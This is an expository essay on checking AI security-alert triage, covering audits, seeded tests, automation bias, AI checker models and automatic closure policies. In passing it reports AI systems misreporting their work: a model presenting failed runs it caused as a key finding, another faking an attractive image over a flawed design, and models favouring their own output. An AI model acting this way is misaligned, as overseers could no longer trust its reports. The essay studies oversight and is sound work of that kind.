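The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that practice ranges from independent verification to "primed" confirmation, and a second nurse's signature can look the same for both. A SOC reviewer is also making a primed check when the ticket opens with the AI's verdict and the operator's comment. Neither field has settled how much an independent second check would add, but both give a SOC reason to doubt the value of a second sign-off when both people rely on the same summary.

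### What random audits can find

An audit, in which someone reinvestigates a sample of closed alerts, works well for finding common faults. If 2% of findings cite evidence that does not exist, a sample of 300 will contain about six such findings.

False closures are usually too rare for this method. In the invented SOC, a random sample of 3,000 benign verdicts has only a 27% chance of including any of the 10 wrong ones. If reviewers correct six of them before the audit, the chance falls to 12%.

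Even if an audit finds no errors in *n* cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 cases that limit is 0.1%, ten times the invented SOC's actual rate of 0.01%. An error rate of 0.1% would mean about 95 missed attacks alongside the 190 that the AI flagged, so the AI could be missing a third of all attacks despite the clean audit.

The SOC would have to audit about 24,500 alerts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong verdict. Even the sample of 3,000 would take 3,750 hours at the 75 minutes per investigation reported in Kohgadai's survey, which is longer than spending two minutes on every alert.

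An audit finds more mistakes if the SOC samples alerts where mistakes are likely. Suppose that five of the 10 wrong verdicts fall among the 5% of cases in which one of the AI's log searches failed. A sample of 1,000 from that group has a 69% chance of including at least one wrong verdict, compared with 10% for a sample of 1,000 from all benign verdicts. The SOC still needs a small random sample of the remaining alerts, or it will never learn that it chose the wrong group.

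Confirmed intrusions are another source of known answers. When the SOC discovers an attack by some other route, such as a customer's complaint, it can search its closed alerts for the same accounts and computers. This takes little work, but it finds wrongly closed alerts only for attacks that are eventually discovered.

### Seeded tests

A seeded test is a case with a known answer that the SOC places in the review queue to measure the catch rate. The simplest kind pairs the original evidence from a past attack with a wrong all-clear, much as Bono did by reversing the verdicts of Microsoft's agent. The SOC can also ask colleagues to imitate an attacker on its network and use the attacks that the AI wrongly clears. This second kind contains real logs and real AI mistakes, but it is expensive because the SOC must stage 1,000 attacks to get 50 tests if the AI misses 5% of them.

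Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded cases. The estimated catch rate *q* is 60%, and a standard way to calculate the range around it is Wilson's formula,

(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *n* is the number of tests and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 46% to 72%. In the invented SOC, that would leave between three and five false closures a year.

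Fifty tests are enough to distinguish a 60% catch rate from a 10% one, but not to show whether a new screen layout has helped. To reliably detect a rise from 60% to 70%, the SOC would need about 350 tests before the change and 350 after it. Individual results are even less precise. A reviewer who catches six of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from 31% to 83%, so managers should not use these scores to rank people.

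Alongside the catch rate, the SOC should record how many correct all-clears reviewers overturn, because a reviewer who rejected every all-clear would have a 100% catch rate. In the example, overturning just 1% of correct all-clears creates 948 needless investigations.

Hospitals run similar exercises. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff worked through a simulated drug administration with planted errors and hazards. They identified or avoided a median of six out of eight, but only 55% noticed that the drug had the wrong strength or form, and the median participant completed one of the seven double-check steps. A good total can hide a serious weakness, and people can reach a right answer without following the procedure meant to produce it. A SOC should break its results down by type of attack and look at which logs reviewers opened.

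Seeded tests tend to overstate how much reviewers catch. Test writers draw on attacks that somebody detected, which are probably easier to catch than those nobody noticed. Reviewers may also learn to recognise tests from signs such as an old date, an employee who has left or a log entry with no match in the live system, in which case the results measure how well they spot tests rather than attacks.

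The tests also change the queue. Adding 50 wrong all-clears to the 10 real ones makes wrong all-clears six times as common, and people find targets more easily when they are more common. This may itself be a benefit. But the catch rate is then measured while the tests are running, and it could fall if the SOC stops them.

Someone outside the review team has to hold the list of test cases. That person makes sure that nobody blocks a real employee's account over a staged attack, and later removes the test cases from the SOC's statistics. They also need to keep reviewers' corrections on those cases out of the AI's stored feedback, or the AI will learn from staged events.

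### Judging first and hiding the verdict

Reviewers who decide before they see the AI's verdict cannot simply adopt it, which would partly explain why people who answered first in the earlier experiments tended to resist wrong advice better. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of step reduced over-reliance on AI.

Judging first takes a lot of analyst time if the first judgement is a real one. Investigating all 94,820 benign verdicts from scratch at 75 minutes each would take almost 120,000 hours, which defeats the purpose of having the AI. People working without the AI also raise more false alarms. At the rates in Bono's trial, the invented SOC would catch about three more attacks a year and escalate about 20,000 more harmless alerts. The real number of extra false alarms would probably be smaller, because phishing made up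 a fifth of the emails in the trial and analysts who expect fewer attacks flag fewer alerts. Even so, judging first makes sense only for a limited group of alerts, such as those on administrators' accounts.

In a version that takes less work, the reviewer sees the alert and the evidence the AI collected, but doesn't see its verdict and explanation until she has recorded a provisional answer. She still depends on the AI's choice of what to search. The software should keep both her provisional and final answers, so that seeded tests can show how often people abandon a correct judgement. If she provisionally judges the alert malicious and the AI judges it benign, it should go to a full investigation, since asking her to reconsider would only bring back the pressure to agree.

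Hiding the AI's verdict from a second reviewer is a related remedy, and another of Skitka's experiments supports it indirectly. Half of the 80 students doing the flight tasks had the automated aid. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for the students without it. Across all 100 events, however, the students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84. This favours giving the AI's help to the first reviewer and withholding it from the second, whose job is to find what the AI missed.

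If a SOC sends only findings the AI judged benign for a second review, reviewers know the AI's verdict from the queue alone. To hide the verdict, the SOC has to mix in findings with other verdicts and remove the ticket's status and the operator's comments from the screen. No experiment has yet compared hidden and visible verdicts among second reviewers in a SOC, so an organisation that hides verdicts should run seeded tests under both conditions.

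### Evidence, instructions and training

People may follow an automated aid because they never look at the other evidence, or because they look and then discount it. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by asking 70 students which of two aircraft engines to shut down. The flight computer indicated a fault in one engine and the gauges indicated a fault in the other, and the students knew how reliable each source was. They usually chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Choosing between two given readings is much easier than flying, but the result suggests putting contrary evidence next to the AI's claim could prevent some errors.

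Links to the original log entries can help reviewers catch the AI's mistakes if they save the reviewer effort. Liu and Gao cite a study in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. A link to one login record makes checking easy in this way, unlike a link to a folder of 10,000 records.

Links are less useful for all-clears than for warnings. A warning usually rests on a recorded event that the reviewer can open, but an all-clear rests mostly on things the AI did not find, which have no log entry to link to. An all-clear should therefore list the logs the AI searched, the period each search covered, the searches that failed and the relevant logs it never opened. A reviewer of the São Paulo login could then see that nobody had checked the mailbox rules. The reviewer also has to ask whether each entry proves the claim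 attached to it, because genuine evidence can still mislead, as it did for the dermatologists who accepted a wrong answer because a source seemed to support it.

Telling people to verify does not seem to achieve much. Half of Skitka's crews saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, and it had no effect. Training that said they must verify had no effect either. Training that explained automation bias and its two kinds of error reduced the wrong instructions that people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. It did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid did not announce them. This is a serious gap for a SOC, because the AI may not mention an attack.

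### Showing uncertainty

An AI can attach a probability to its verdict, but a reviewer has to know what to do with the number. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, connect it to the cost of each error. If a missed attack costs *C*ₘ and a false alarm costs *C*ₐ, an alert with probability *t* of being an attack is worth escalating when *t* × *C*ₘ is at least (1 − *t*) × *C*ₐ. The threshold is therefore

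*t* = *C*ₐ / (*C*ₐ + *C*ₘ)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, any alert with more than a 9.1% chance of being an attack should go to an investigator. That includes an alert that the AI is 90% sure is harmless, although most people would read "90% benign" as permission to close it. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to about 0.1%.

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the idea on a public set of network records with two standard classifiers. To represent analysts who trust raw scores too much, their program escalated only alerts scored at 70% or above. It missed more attacks than a baseline with a 50% threshold. When the program used corrected probabilities and the 9.1% threshold, the cost of its errors fell by orders of magnitude.

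The simulation involved no analysts, and its result follows largely from the chosen thresholds, since a stricter rule for escalation will always miss at least as many attacks on the same scores. It illustrates well the harm that misreading a score would cause, but it provides no evidence on how analysts read scores. The method also needs calibrated probabilities, so that, for example, about one in ten alerts scored at 10% are attacks. A SOC that seldom learns about its false closures will struggle to calibrate the lowest scores, which are the ones that matter here.

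A plain recommendation to escalate may work better than a percentage. An "uncertain" label is probably too weak by itself, since analysts at the university SOC closed 65% of the Companion's uncertain findings as benign.

### Forced reviews and workload limits

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes matching the depth of review to the reviewer's capacity. The setting is a submarine, where one sailor monitors a network of nearly 1,000 devices alongside other duties. Software would estimate how busy the crew is from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby ships. It would then handle an alert automatically, ask the sailor to check the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, request a full audit or pass the case to a team on shore.

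A SOC could estimate load from the length of its queue and the number of open incidents. Conklin and colleagues recognise the danger that hiding alerts from busy people trains them to approve whatever remains. Attacks may also come when staff are busiest. Conklin and colleagues' design therefore treats the level of threat separately from workload, keeps every hidden case for later audit, and regularly forces people to review a sample. The design has not been trialled, and they present its central claim, that surroundings predict how well people review, as a hypothesis.

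Forced reviews would rarely find an attack in the invented SOC. Fully investigating 1% of the benign verdicts would take nearly 1,200 hours, with about a 10% chance that the sample included any of the 10 wrong ones. The reason to do forced reviews is to give reviewers regular practice at working without the AI's conclusion. Including some of the seeded tests in the forced sample would show whether that practice helps.

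Workload limits are easier to justify with arithmetic. At two minutes each, a reviewer handles 240 findings in an eight-hour shift and sees a wrong all-clear about once in 40 shifts. A limit of 60 findings gives her eight minutes for each, long enough to open a log or two, but the SOC then needs four times as many reviewers or has to leave three-quarters of the findings unreviewed. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists high workloads, interruptions and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons nurses skip checks. This supports limits in principle but doesn't show where to set them. If the SOC cannot staff the limit, it is better to decide openly which findings get a proper review than to let tired reviewers decide by skimming.

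### A second model as the checker

A SOC might ask a second language model to review the first one's findings, since software does not get tired. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, a design that had one agent challenge another missed far fewer attacks than the common designs. How much the second model helps depends on whether it examines the evidence or only reads the first model's report.

Liu and Gao studied this with models that judge whether code is vulnerable. They used 916 functions (short units of code), each in a vulnerable and a repaired version. The models received the code with notes that appeared to come from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, while others falsely stated that a vulnerable function had the safety check it was missing, or that a repaired function lacked one. The main model, deepseek-chat, gave these results.

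| Code | False note | Correct with true notes | Correct with false notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | The safety check is present | 75% | 64% |
| Repaired | The safety check is missing | 67% | 79% |

False assurances made the model miss real flaws, while false warnings made it more accurate. After a warning, the model looked for the relevant check and found it, but after an assurance it had a reason to stop looking. It disputed at least 80% of false warnings in its answers but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually have found the error had it checked.

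They then repeated the comparison on seven new models, with the hypothesis fixed in advance. On average, false assurances again swayed verdicts more than false warnings did, and they significantly reduced the detection of vulnerable code in four of the seven models. This resembles Bono's trial, where analysts questioned verdicts of "malicious" but deferred to verdicts of "harmless". A checking model that reads the first model's all-clear may therefore tend to defer to it, which is also the main weakness of human reviewers.

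Instructions were as unreliable for models as for Skitka's students. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of code, but on new code the gain shrank to 8 points and was no longer statistically significant. Printing the relevant line of code beside each claim did not help, even when the line contradicted the claim. Asking the model to judge the code before showing it the notes gave little protection against false assurances.

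The remedy that still worked on new data was to separate verification from judgement. One request asked the model to check each claim against the code. A second asked for the verdict and listed the refuted claims as contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% without reducing it under true notes. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance. Removing the refuted claims without comment had helped less in development, so a SOC that adopts the method should show the reviewer which claims the checker contradicted.

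The experiment was easier than security triage in one important way, because the code in front of the model contained everything needed to refute a false note. A checker in a SOC has to search the logs itself, including those the first model never opened. Otherwise it can confirm every statement in a finding and still miss the attack.

Models also share limitations, so one model checking another can miss its errors. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that a benchmark's makers tried replacing human evaluators with an AI judge, which scored one model almost three times too high. That model had faked an attractive image of a building, although its actual 3D design was flawed. Detecting this required opening the design in professional software, which the judge was also bad at using. The judge still ranked the models in the right order.

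*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes another mistake that a checker could easily pass. While running an experiment for the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A triage agent makes the same kind of mistake if its log search times out and it reports that it found no suspicious activity. A checker that reads only the reported finding cannot detect either mistake.

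Models may also favour their own work. In a hiring experiment, language models preferred résumés they had written to ones written by people, even when the quality was similar. The size of any such preference in alert triage is unknown, but the possibility is a reason to be careful about letting a model decide between its own all-clear and an analyst's objection. Using a different company's model as the checker may reduce this bias, but Liu and Gao found the same trust in assurances across models from several vendors.

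These results support using the checker to choose which all-clears people examine. Suppose that in the invented SOC a second model flags five of the 10 wrong all-clears and 1% of the correct ones. Reviewers would then receive 953 alerts. About one in 190 would be an attack, compared with one in 9,500 in the full queue. Investigating them for 75 minutes each would take about 1,190 hours, just over a third of the time needed to skim the full queue, and could find five attacks. The alerts for the other five would stay closed unless an audit included them.

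Seeded tests can measure how often the checker and the reviewers miss the same attacks. If each catches 60% of the seeded cases and their errors are independent, about eight cases in 50 will get past both. If 15 get past both, the checker is mostly finding attacks that reviewers would have caught anyway, and the SOC would gain more from a model that searches different logs.

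## Alerts that the AI closes without a person

The operator rule applies when someone records a verdict. If the AI closes alerts by itself, no reviewer sees the São Paulo login. People still decide what happens to it, but in advance, by choosing which types of alert the AI may close, how confident it must be and which cases are exceptions.

These choices make up a closure policy, which can determine the verdicts on a huge number of alerts. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that Sophos runs on its customers' alerts. Over six months, the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, so whoever set its threshold decided about 1.9 million verdicts without reviewing the individual alerts.

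### Separation at the level of policy

A SOC can keep the idea behind the operator rule by applying it to the policy. Let *W*(*v*) be the people who wrote or configured version *v* of the policy, and *A*(*v*) the people who approved it. User *u* may approve the version only if

*u* ∉ *W*(*v*)

and may audit the closures made under it only if

*u* ∉ *W*(*v*) ∪ *A*(*v*)

The auditor must be independent of the approver as well as the author, because every false closure she finds is also evidence that the approver made a mistake. US bank guidance on models, which separates validators from developers, fits this arrangement better than it fits individual alerts.

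The rules for reversing automatic closure should be looser than the rules for allowing it. Any reviewer should be able to reopen a closed alert. Any auditor should be able to suspend the closure policy without anyone else's approval, since suspending it only sends alerts back to people. Restarting the policy needs a fresh approval because the AI will again close alerts that no person has seen.

A version has to include the model, its instructions, its stored feedback and any lists it relies on, such as the company's VPN addresses. If the supplier updates the model, the AI may close different alerts at the same threshold, so the SOC should treat the update as a policy change.

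Thoughtworks' *Securing AI-native systems beyond human-in-the-loop controls* lists the policy layer as an additional target for attackers once people stop approving individual actions. Thoughtworks is a consultancy that advises on such systems, but its point is sound because changing one threshold could hide more than any single stolen analyst account. The agent identity's permissions should also limit it to closing the alert types that the policy names.

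### One policy change from proposal to withdrawal

Suppose a SOC received 2,000 impossible-traveller alerts in the past six months, and 20 were real attacks. Ana proposes that the AI close these alerts when one of the two logins came through the company VPN and the AI estimates at least a 95% chance that the activity is harmless. She exempts administrators' accounts, sets an expiry date and states what would make the SOC withdraw the policy.

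A colleague then runs the policy on the 2,000 past alerts without changing their status. It would have closed 1,400 of them and left all 20 attacks open. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a policy that closes 14% of attacks would still have a 5% chance of closing none of these 20.

In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026), two of whom work at the technology company Baidu, built a procedure around this kind of trial, using alerts from a large company's SOC. A language model repeatedly rewrites the triage instructions, and the software accepts a version only if it misses no threat among 100 past alerts. If no version passes, the alerts go to people. The procedure produced a version that passed for each of the four types of alert they tried.

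They then tested each version on 150 later alerts. The instructions still missed no threats in three alert types, but on alerts about suspicious processes they missed 19% of the threats, or about 12 out of 60. Two of the other trials had contained only eight and nine threats, so missing none there meant little. The trials also treated analysts' past decisions as the correct answers, so if an analyst had wrongly dismissed an attack, closing it would have counted as a success.

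Ana's trial therefore needs to include alerts that she did not use when writing the policy, along with confirmed intrusions or staged attacks. Ben, who did not help write the policy, examines the results and decides whether to approve it. He has good reason to be thorough, because two full working days spent on a policy that closes 1,400 alerts every six months come to about 40 seconds per alert in the first six months alone. He should also get a manager to accept the risk. Sasha Slankamenac of the software company Dariel told IT-Online that leadership should decide which processes can tolerate automatic action, and that specialists should then configure the controls.

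Ben approves the policy for one office for two weeks, then for the whole company. Aaron Bugal, a security chief at Sophos, told PCQuest that reviewing an autonomous system's decisions is especially important in the first 90 to 180 days.

Chloe, who neither wrote nor approved the policy, runs the audit. She could use Sophos's method, in which the system takes some of the alerts it was about to close and sends them to analysts instead. Sophos draws equally from each category of alert so that the most common kinds do not dominate the sample. Because analysts see these alerts before closure, they can also stop any attack in the sample while it is still happening.

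In the sixth week, one diverted alert turns out to be an attack. An intruder had stolen an employee's email and VPN passwords and logged in through the VPN. Ana had assumed that a login from a VPN address came from the employee. Chloe suspends the policy that afternoon. Each closure carries the policy's version number, so the software can find and reopen the roughly 225 alerts closed under the policy. Investigating them at 75 minutes each will take about 280 hours. If nobody had noticed the problem for six months, it would have taken five times as long.

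Chen and colleagues also restart their procedure when a sampled check finds a missed threat, though they acknowledge that this detects the failure only after it has happened. A significant fall in accuracy also triggers a restart and may give an earlier warning. Each new version of the policy learns only from recent alerts because old lessons go out of date, but this may discard the only example of a rare attack.

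### The case for automatic closure

The best argument for automatic closure is that many of the alerts would have gone unread anyway. *Carbon Filter* (2025), a study of alerts from individual computers, reports that a single customer can face tens of millions a day. Reading ten million alerts at one second each would take about 350 people a full working day. Smaller SOCs fall behind too. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites a study in which SOCs ignored 62% of their alerts.

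If analysts read the other 38% of alerts and catch 90% of the attacks among them, they catch 34% of all attacks. An AI that examines every alert and misses 40% of attacks would catch 60%. That miss rate is about the best among the five common designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested. The gap is smaller if analysts skip the alerts least likely to matter. An AI can also rank unread alerts without closing them, so this argument supports automatic investigation more firmly than automatic closure.

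Executives most often cite speed as the reason to remove human review. At the RSAC security conference in March 2026, Francis deSouza of Google Cloud, which sells automated defences, said that a human in the loop is "just too slow when you have an agentic attack", according to IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026). Emma Smith and Shaun Khalfan buy such defences as the heads of security at Vodafone and PayPal. Smith said that human review is not a long-term solution for operations at scale, and Khalfan said that PayPal had already dropped it in "some high-confidence use cases".

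Fast attacks are a good reason to block accounts automatically but a much weaker reason to close alerts automatically, because a SOC gains nothing by recording a benign verdict within seconds. Automatic closure saves time only by shortening the queue, so that analysts reach the real attacks sooner. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, makes this case in *Journey to AlertZero* but lets customers choose which steps need a person's approval.

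Human review may also add little. Thoughtworks argues that a person can challenge the AI's outputs when checking ten a day, but approves whatever arrives when facing 100,000. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed nearly half of the phishing emails it had wrongly cleared. Begimher and colleagues put the usual detection rate of tier-2 analysts at 85% to 90%, below their agent's 97.1%, although the human range comes from operational data and the agent's figure from simulated cases.

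Vendors' own results make closing alerts without a person look safer than they can prove. According to Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* (2026), Stellar Cyber's system closed 64% of 138,475 alerts during customer trials. A 99.7% agreement rate leaves about 415 disagreements, and it does not show how many of them were attacks that the AI closed.

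### The case for a human verdict on each alert

In Rowe's *AI in the SOC*, Dan Petrillo of BlueVoyant argues against full autonomy because he considers the damage from missed attacks unacceptable. BlueVoyant sells security services that combine AI with human analysts, so it benefits if customers keep paying for people, but independent tests give his argument some support.

Tsegai and colleagues found that four of the five common designs they tested dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when the agent's searches returned no records. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong log or the wrong hour. The agents also searched about as much before closing an alert as before escalating one. Requiring stronger evidence for closure need not create much extra work. The researchers' own design does this, and it escalated 18.4% of alerts in a test where 18% were attacks.

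Accuracy can also fall after the SOC has set its threshold. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a triage model at CrowdStrike. The analysts they worked with were comfortable with automatic closure if 98% of the closed alerts were harmless. The model met that standard on the data used to set the threshold, but in the following week only 90.8% of the alerts it closed were harmless. CrowdStrike's public summary, *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, says the model lets customers close far more harmless alerts "automatically and safely" but does not mention the decline.

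Petrillo's second objection is that the AI may lack context. If a firewall update breaks the software that reads the firewall's logs, months of evidence may be missing, and someone who knows the network has to work out what happened. An AI that treats missing logs as a sign that nothing is wrong would close alerts throughout that period. Local knowledge is a less decisive argument for human review, because a SOC can write some of it into the policy, and analysts at an outside provider may lack it too.

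Some security executives think organisations are not ready to hand control of their security to AI. Erez Yalon of Checkmarx, which sells software security tools, told IT Brew that a company too immature to expand its staff is too immature to let AI control its security. David Boda of Nationwide Building Society, a customer rather than a vendor, would not let an agent lead his defences today but expects he may have to later.

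Attackers can also adapt to whatever the AI closes. Even without seeing the policy, they can try several kinds of harmless-looking activity and notice which ones provoke no response. Khanna and colleagues' software for improving the model's instructions first produced fixed cut-offs that would have made this easy, such as calling a detection benign if its prevalence was 70 or more. An intruder using a common administration tool could have passed that test. The researchers rejected such rules as brittle, even though they were 87.5% accurate at that stage, compared with 72.0% for the more flexible instructions.

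Turcotte and colleagues consider this risk low for the Sophos system, which learns from analysts' decisions, because an attacker would first have to imitate harmless activity consistently enough to fool the analysts. That argument is reasonable for an attacker trying to train the system to close new kinds of alerts, but less convincing for one who copies activity that analysts already dismiss. Ndichu and colleagues report that the field still lacks an auditable way to use past closures for tuning without risking blind spots that attackers control.

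A closure policy also affects accountability, because Ben is answerable for approving a rule but has never seen the alert that the rule closed. If a customer asks why nobody acted on that alert, the SOC can point to the policy, the trial and Ben's approval, but not to anyone who judged the evidence. That is probably enough for thousands of repeated newsletter reports, but many organisations will want a person to have looked at an alert about a director's account.

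### Documented failures

There is no well-sourced public case of a named organisation suffering a breach because an AI triage system closed the alert. The closest documented example comes from Turcotte and colleagues, who estimated their system's false negative rate at 1.36%, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. Most of these mistakes did little harm because the same attack set off other alerts that the system handled correctly, but in two cases the system missed the incident entirely.

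Both misses began with analysts mislabelling earlier alerts, because the system learned from those labels. The customers and the damage, if any, are not public. The system is a conventional statistical classifier, not a language model, so the cases provide little evidence about how often an AI agent would invent an explanation or skip a log.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence of safety. D3 Security's *100 Wrong Verdicts a Day* points out that a false closure may go unnoticed until investigators trace a breach back to its first alert. D3 sells a competing AI product, but the point applies to any system whose closures nobody audits.

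Wrong automated responses are easier to find. On 30 April 2026, Microsoft released an update to Defender, its antivirus software, that flagged two genuine DigiCert root certificates as malware. Computers use root certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert root certificates as malware*, from Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team, explains that Defender quarantined the certificates automatically, which put secure connections and software checks at risk. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, administrators soon reported the problem and Microsoft corrected the detection.

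A faulty malware signature caused this incident, not an AI triage agent, but it shows why a closure policy needs a limited release. One central change reached many organisations before anyone could object. People noticed quickly because something visibly went wrong on their machines, which would not happen with a false closure.

### Authority by confidence or by consequence

Many products let the AI act alone when it is sure enough. Blackpoint Cyber's agent, for example, contains "high-confidence" threats to user accounts by itself, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026). Randall Degges of the software company Snyk told IT Brew that an organisation might decide when to allow this by logging the AI's decisions, having people judge whether they would have made the same ones, and removing the person as the score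 approaches 100%. That score measures agreement, so it has the same weakness as Stellar Cyber's figure.

The AI's own confidence is an even poorer guide. Khanna and colleagues found that once their model had reasoned to a verdict, its confidence was almost total whether the verdict was right or wrong. They had to train a second model to estimate how likely each verdict was to be correct. Without training, the second model identified no alerts that met the high-confidence standard.

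Slankamenac prefers to base an AI agent's authority on the consequences of each action. The agent may gather evidence or isolate one computer with little or no approval, because the effect is small and easy to undo. It should have less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, affect more systems or change who has access. He accepts that staff may have to reverse one or two percent of automatic actions by hand.

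Wrongly closing an alert can do more harm than wrongly isolating a computer, even though closing an alert changes nothing on the network and anyone can reopen it. Suppose that at 2 a.m. a program on a finance employee's laptop starts reading saved passwords, and the AI estimates a 97% probability that it is the company's own inventory tool. If the AI isolates the laptop and the program is harmless, the employee can't connect in the morning, phones the help desk and loses an hour. If it closes the alert and the program belongs to an intruder, the intruder has the passwords and nobody is investigating.

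If the lost hour costs £50 and a successful theft costs £500,000, isolating the laptop has an expected cost of about £49 (97% of £50) and closing the alert has an expected cost of £15,000 (3% of £500,000), assuming that isolation would stop the theft. The employee's phone call also ensures that a wrong isolation is corrected, while nothing prompts anyone to correct a wrong closure. A SOC cannot isolate every laptop on a 3% suspicion, but it can leave the alert open for an analyst.

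The two approaches disagree most about decisions like this one. The table assumes a confidence threshold of 95%.

| Decision | By confidence | By consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Close a report about a newsletter, 99% sure it is harmless | AI | AI |
| Close the password alert, 97% sure it is harmless | AI | Person |
| Isolate one office laptop, 60% sure of an attack | Person | AI |
| Isolate a hospital's main server, 99% sure of an attack | AI | Person |

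A SOC can use both an alert's severity and the AI's confidence to decide which alerts to send to a person. In a thesis at the University of Venice, Zane built an agent that sends its verdict to a second AI, the challenger, if the alert is severe or the agent's confidence is low. A SOC could send the same cases to a person instead. The test covered only 60 alerts.

The AI's confidence alone cannot justify closing some alerts. Under the threshold from Chowdhury and Tanvir's work, if a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the AI may close an alert when the chance of an attack is below about 1%. Auditors can support the claim that the chance is that low with about 300 closures and no misses. For an administrator's account, where a missed attack might be 10,000 times as bad, the limit is about 0.01%, and auditors would need around 30,000 closures of comparable alerts without a miss.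 Few SOCs will have that many, so most have no sound basis for letting the AI close those alerts alone.
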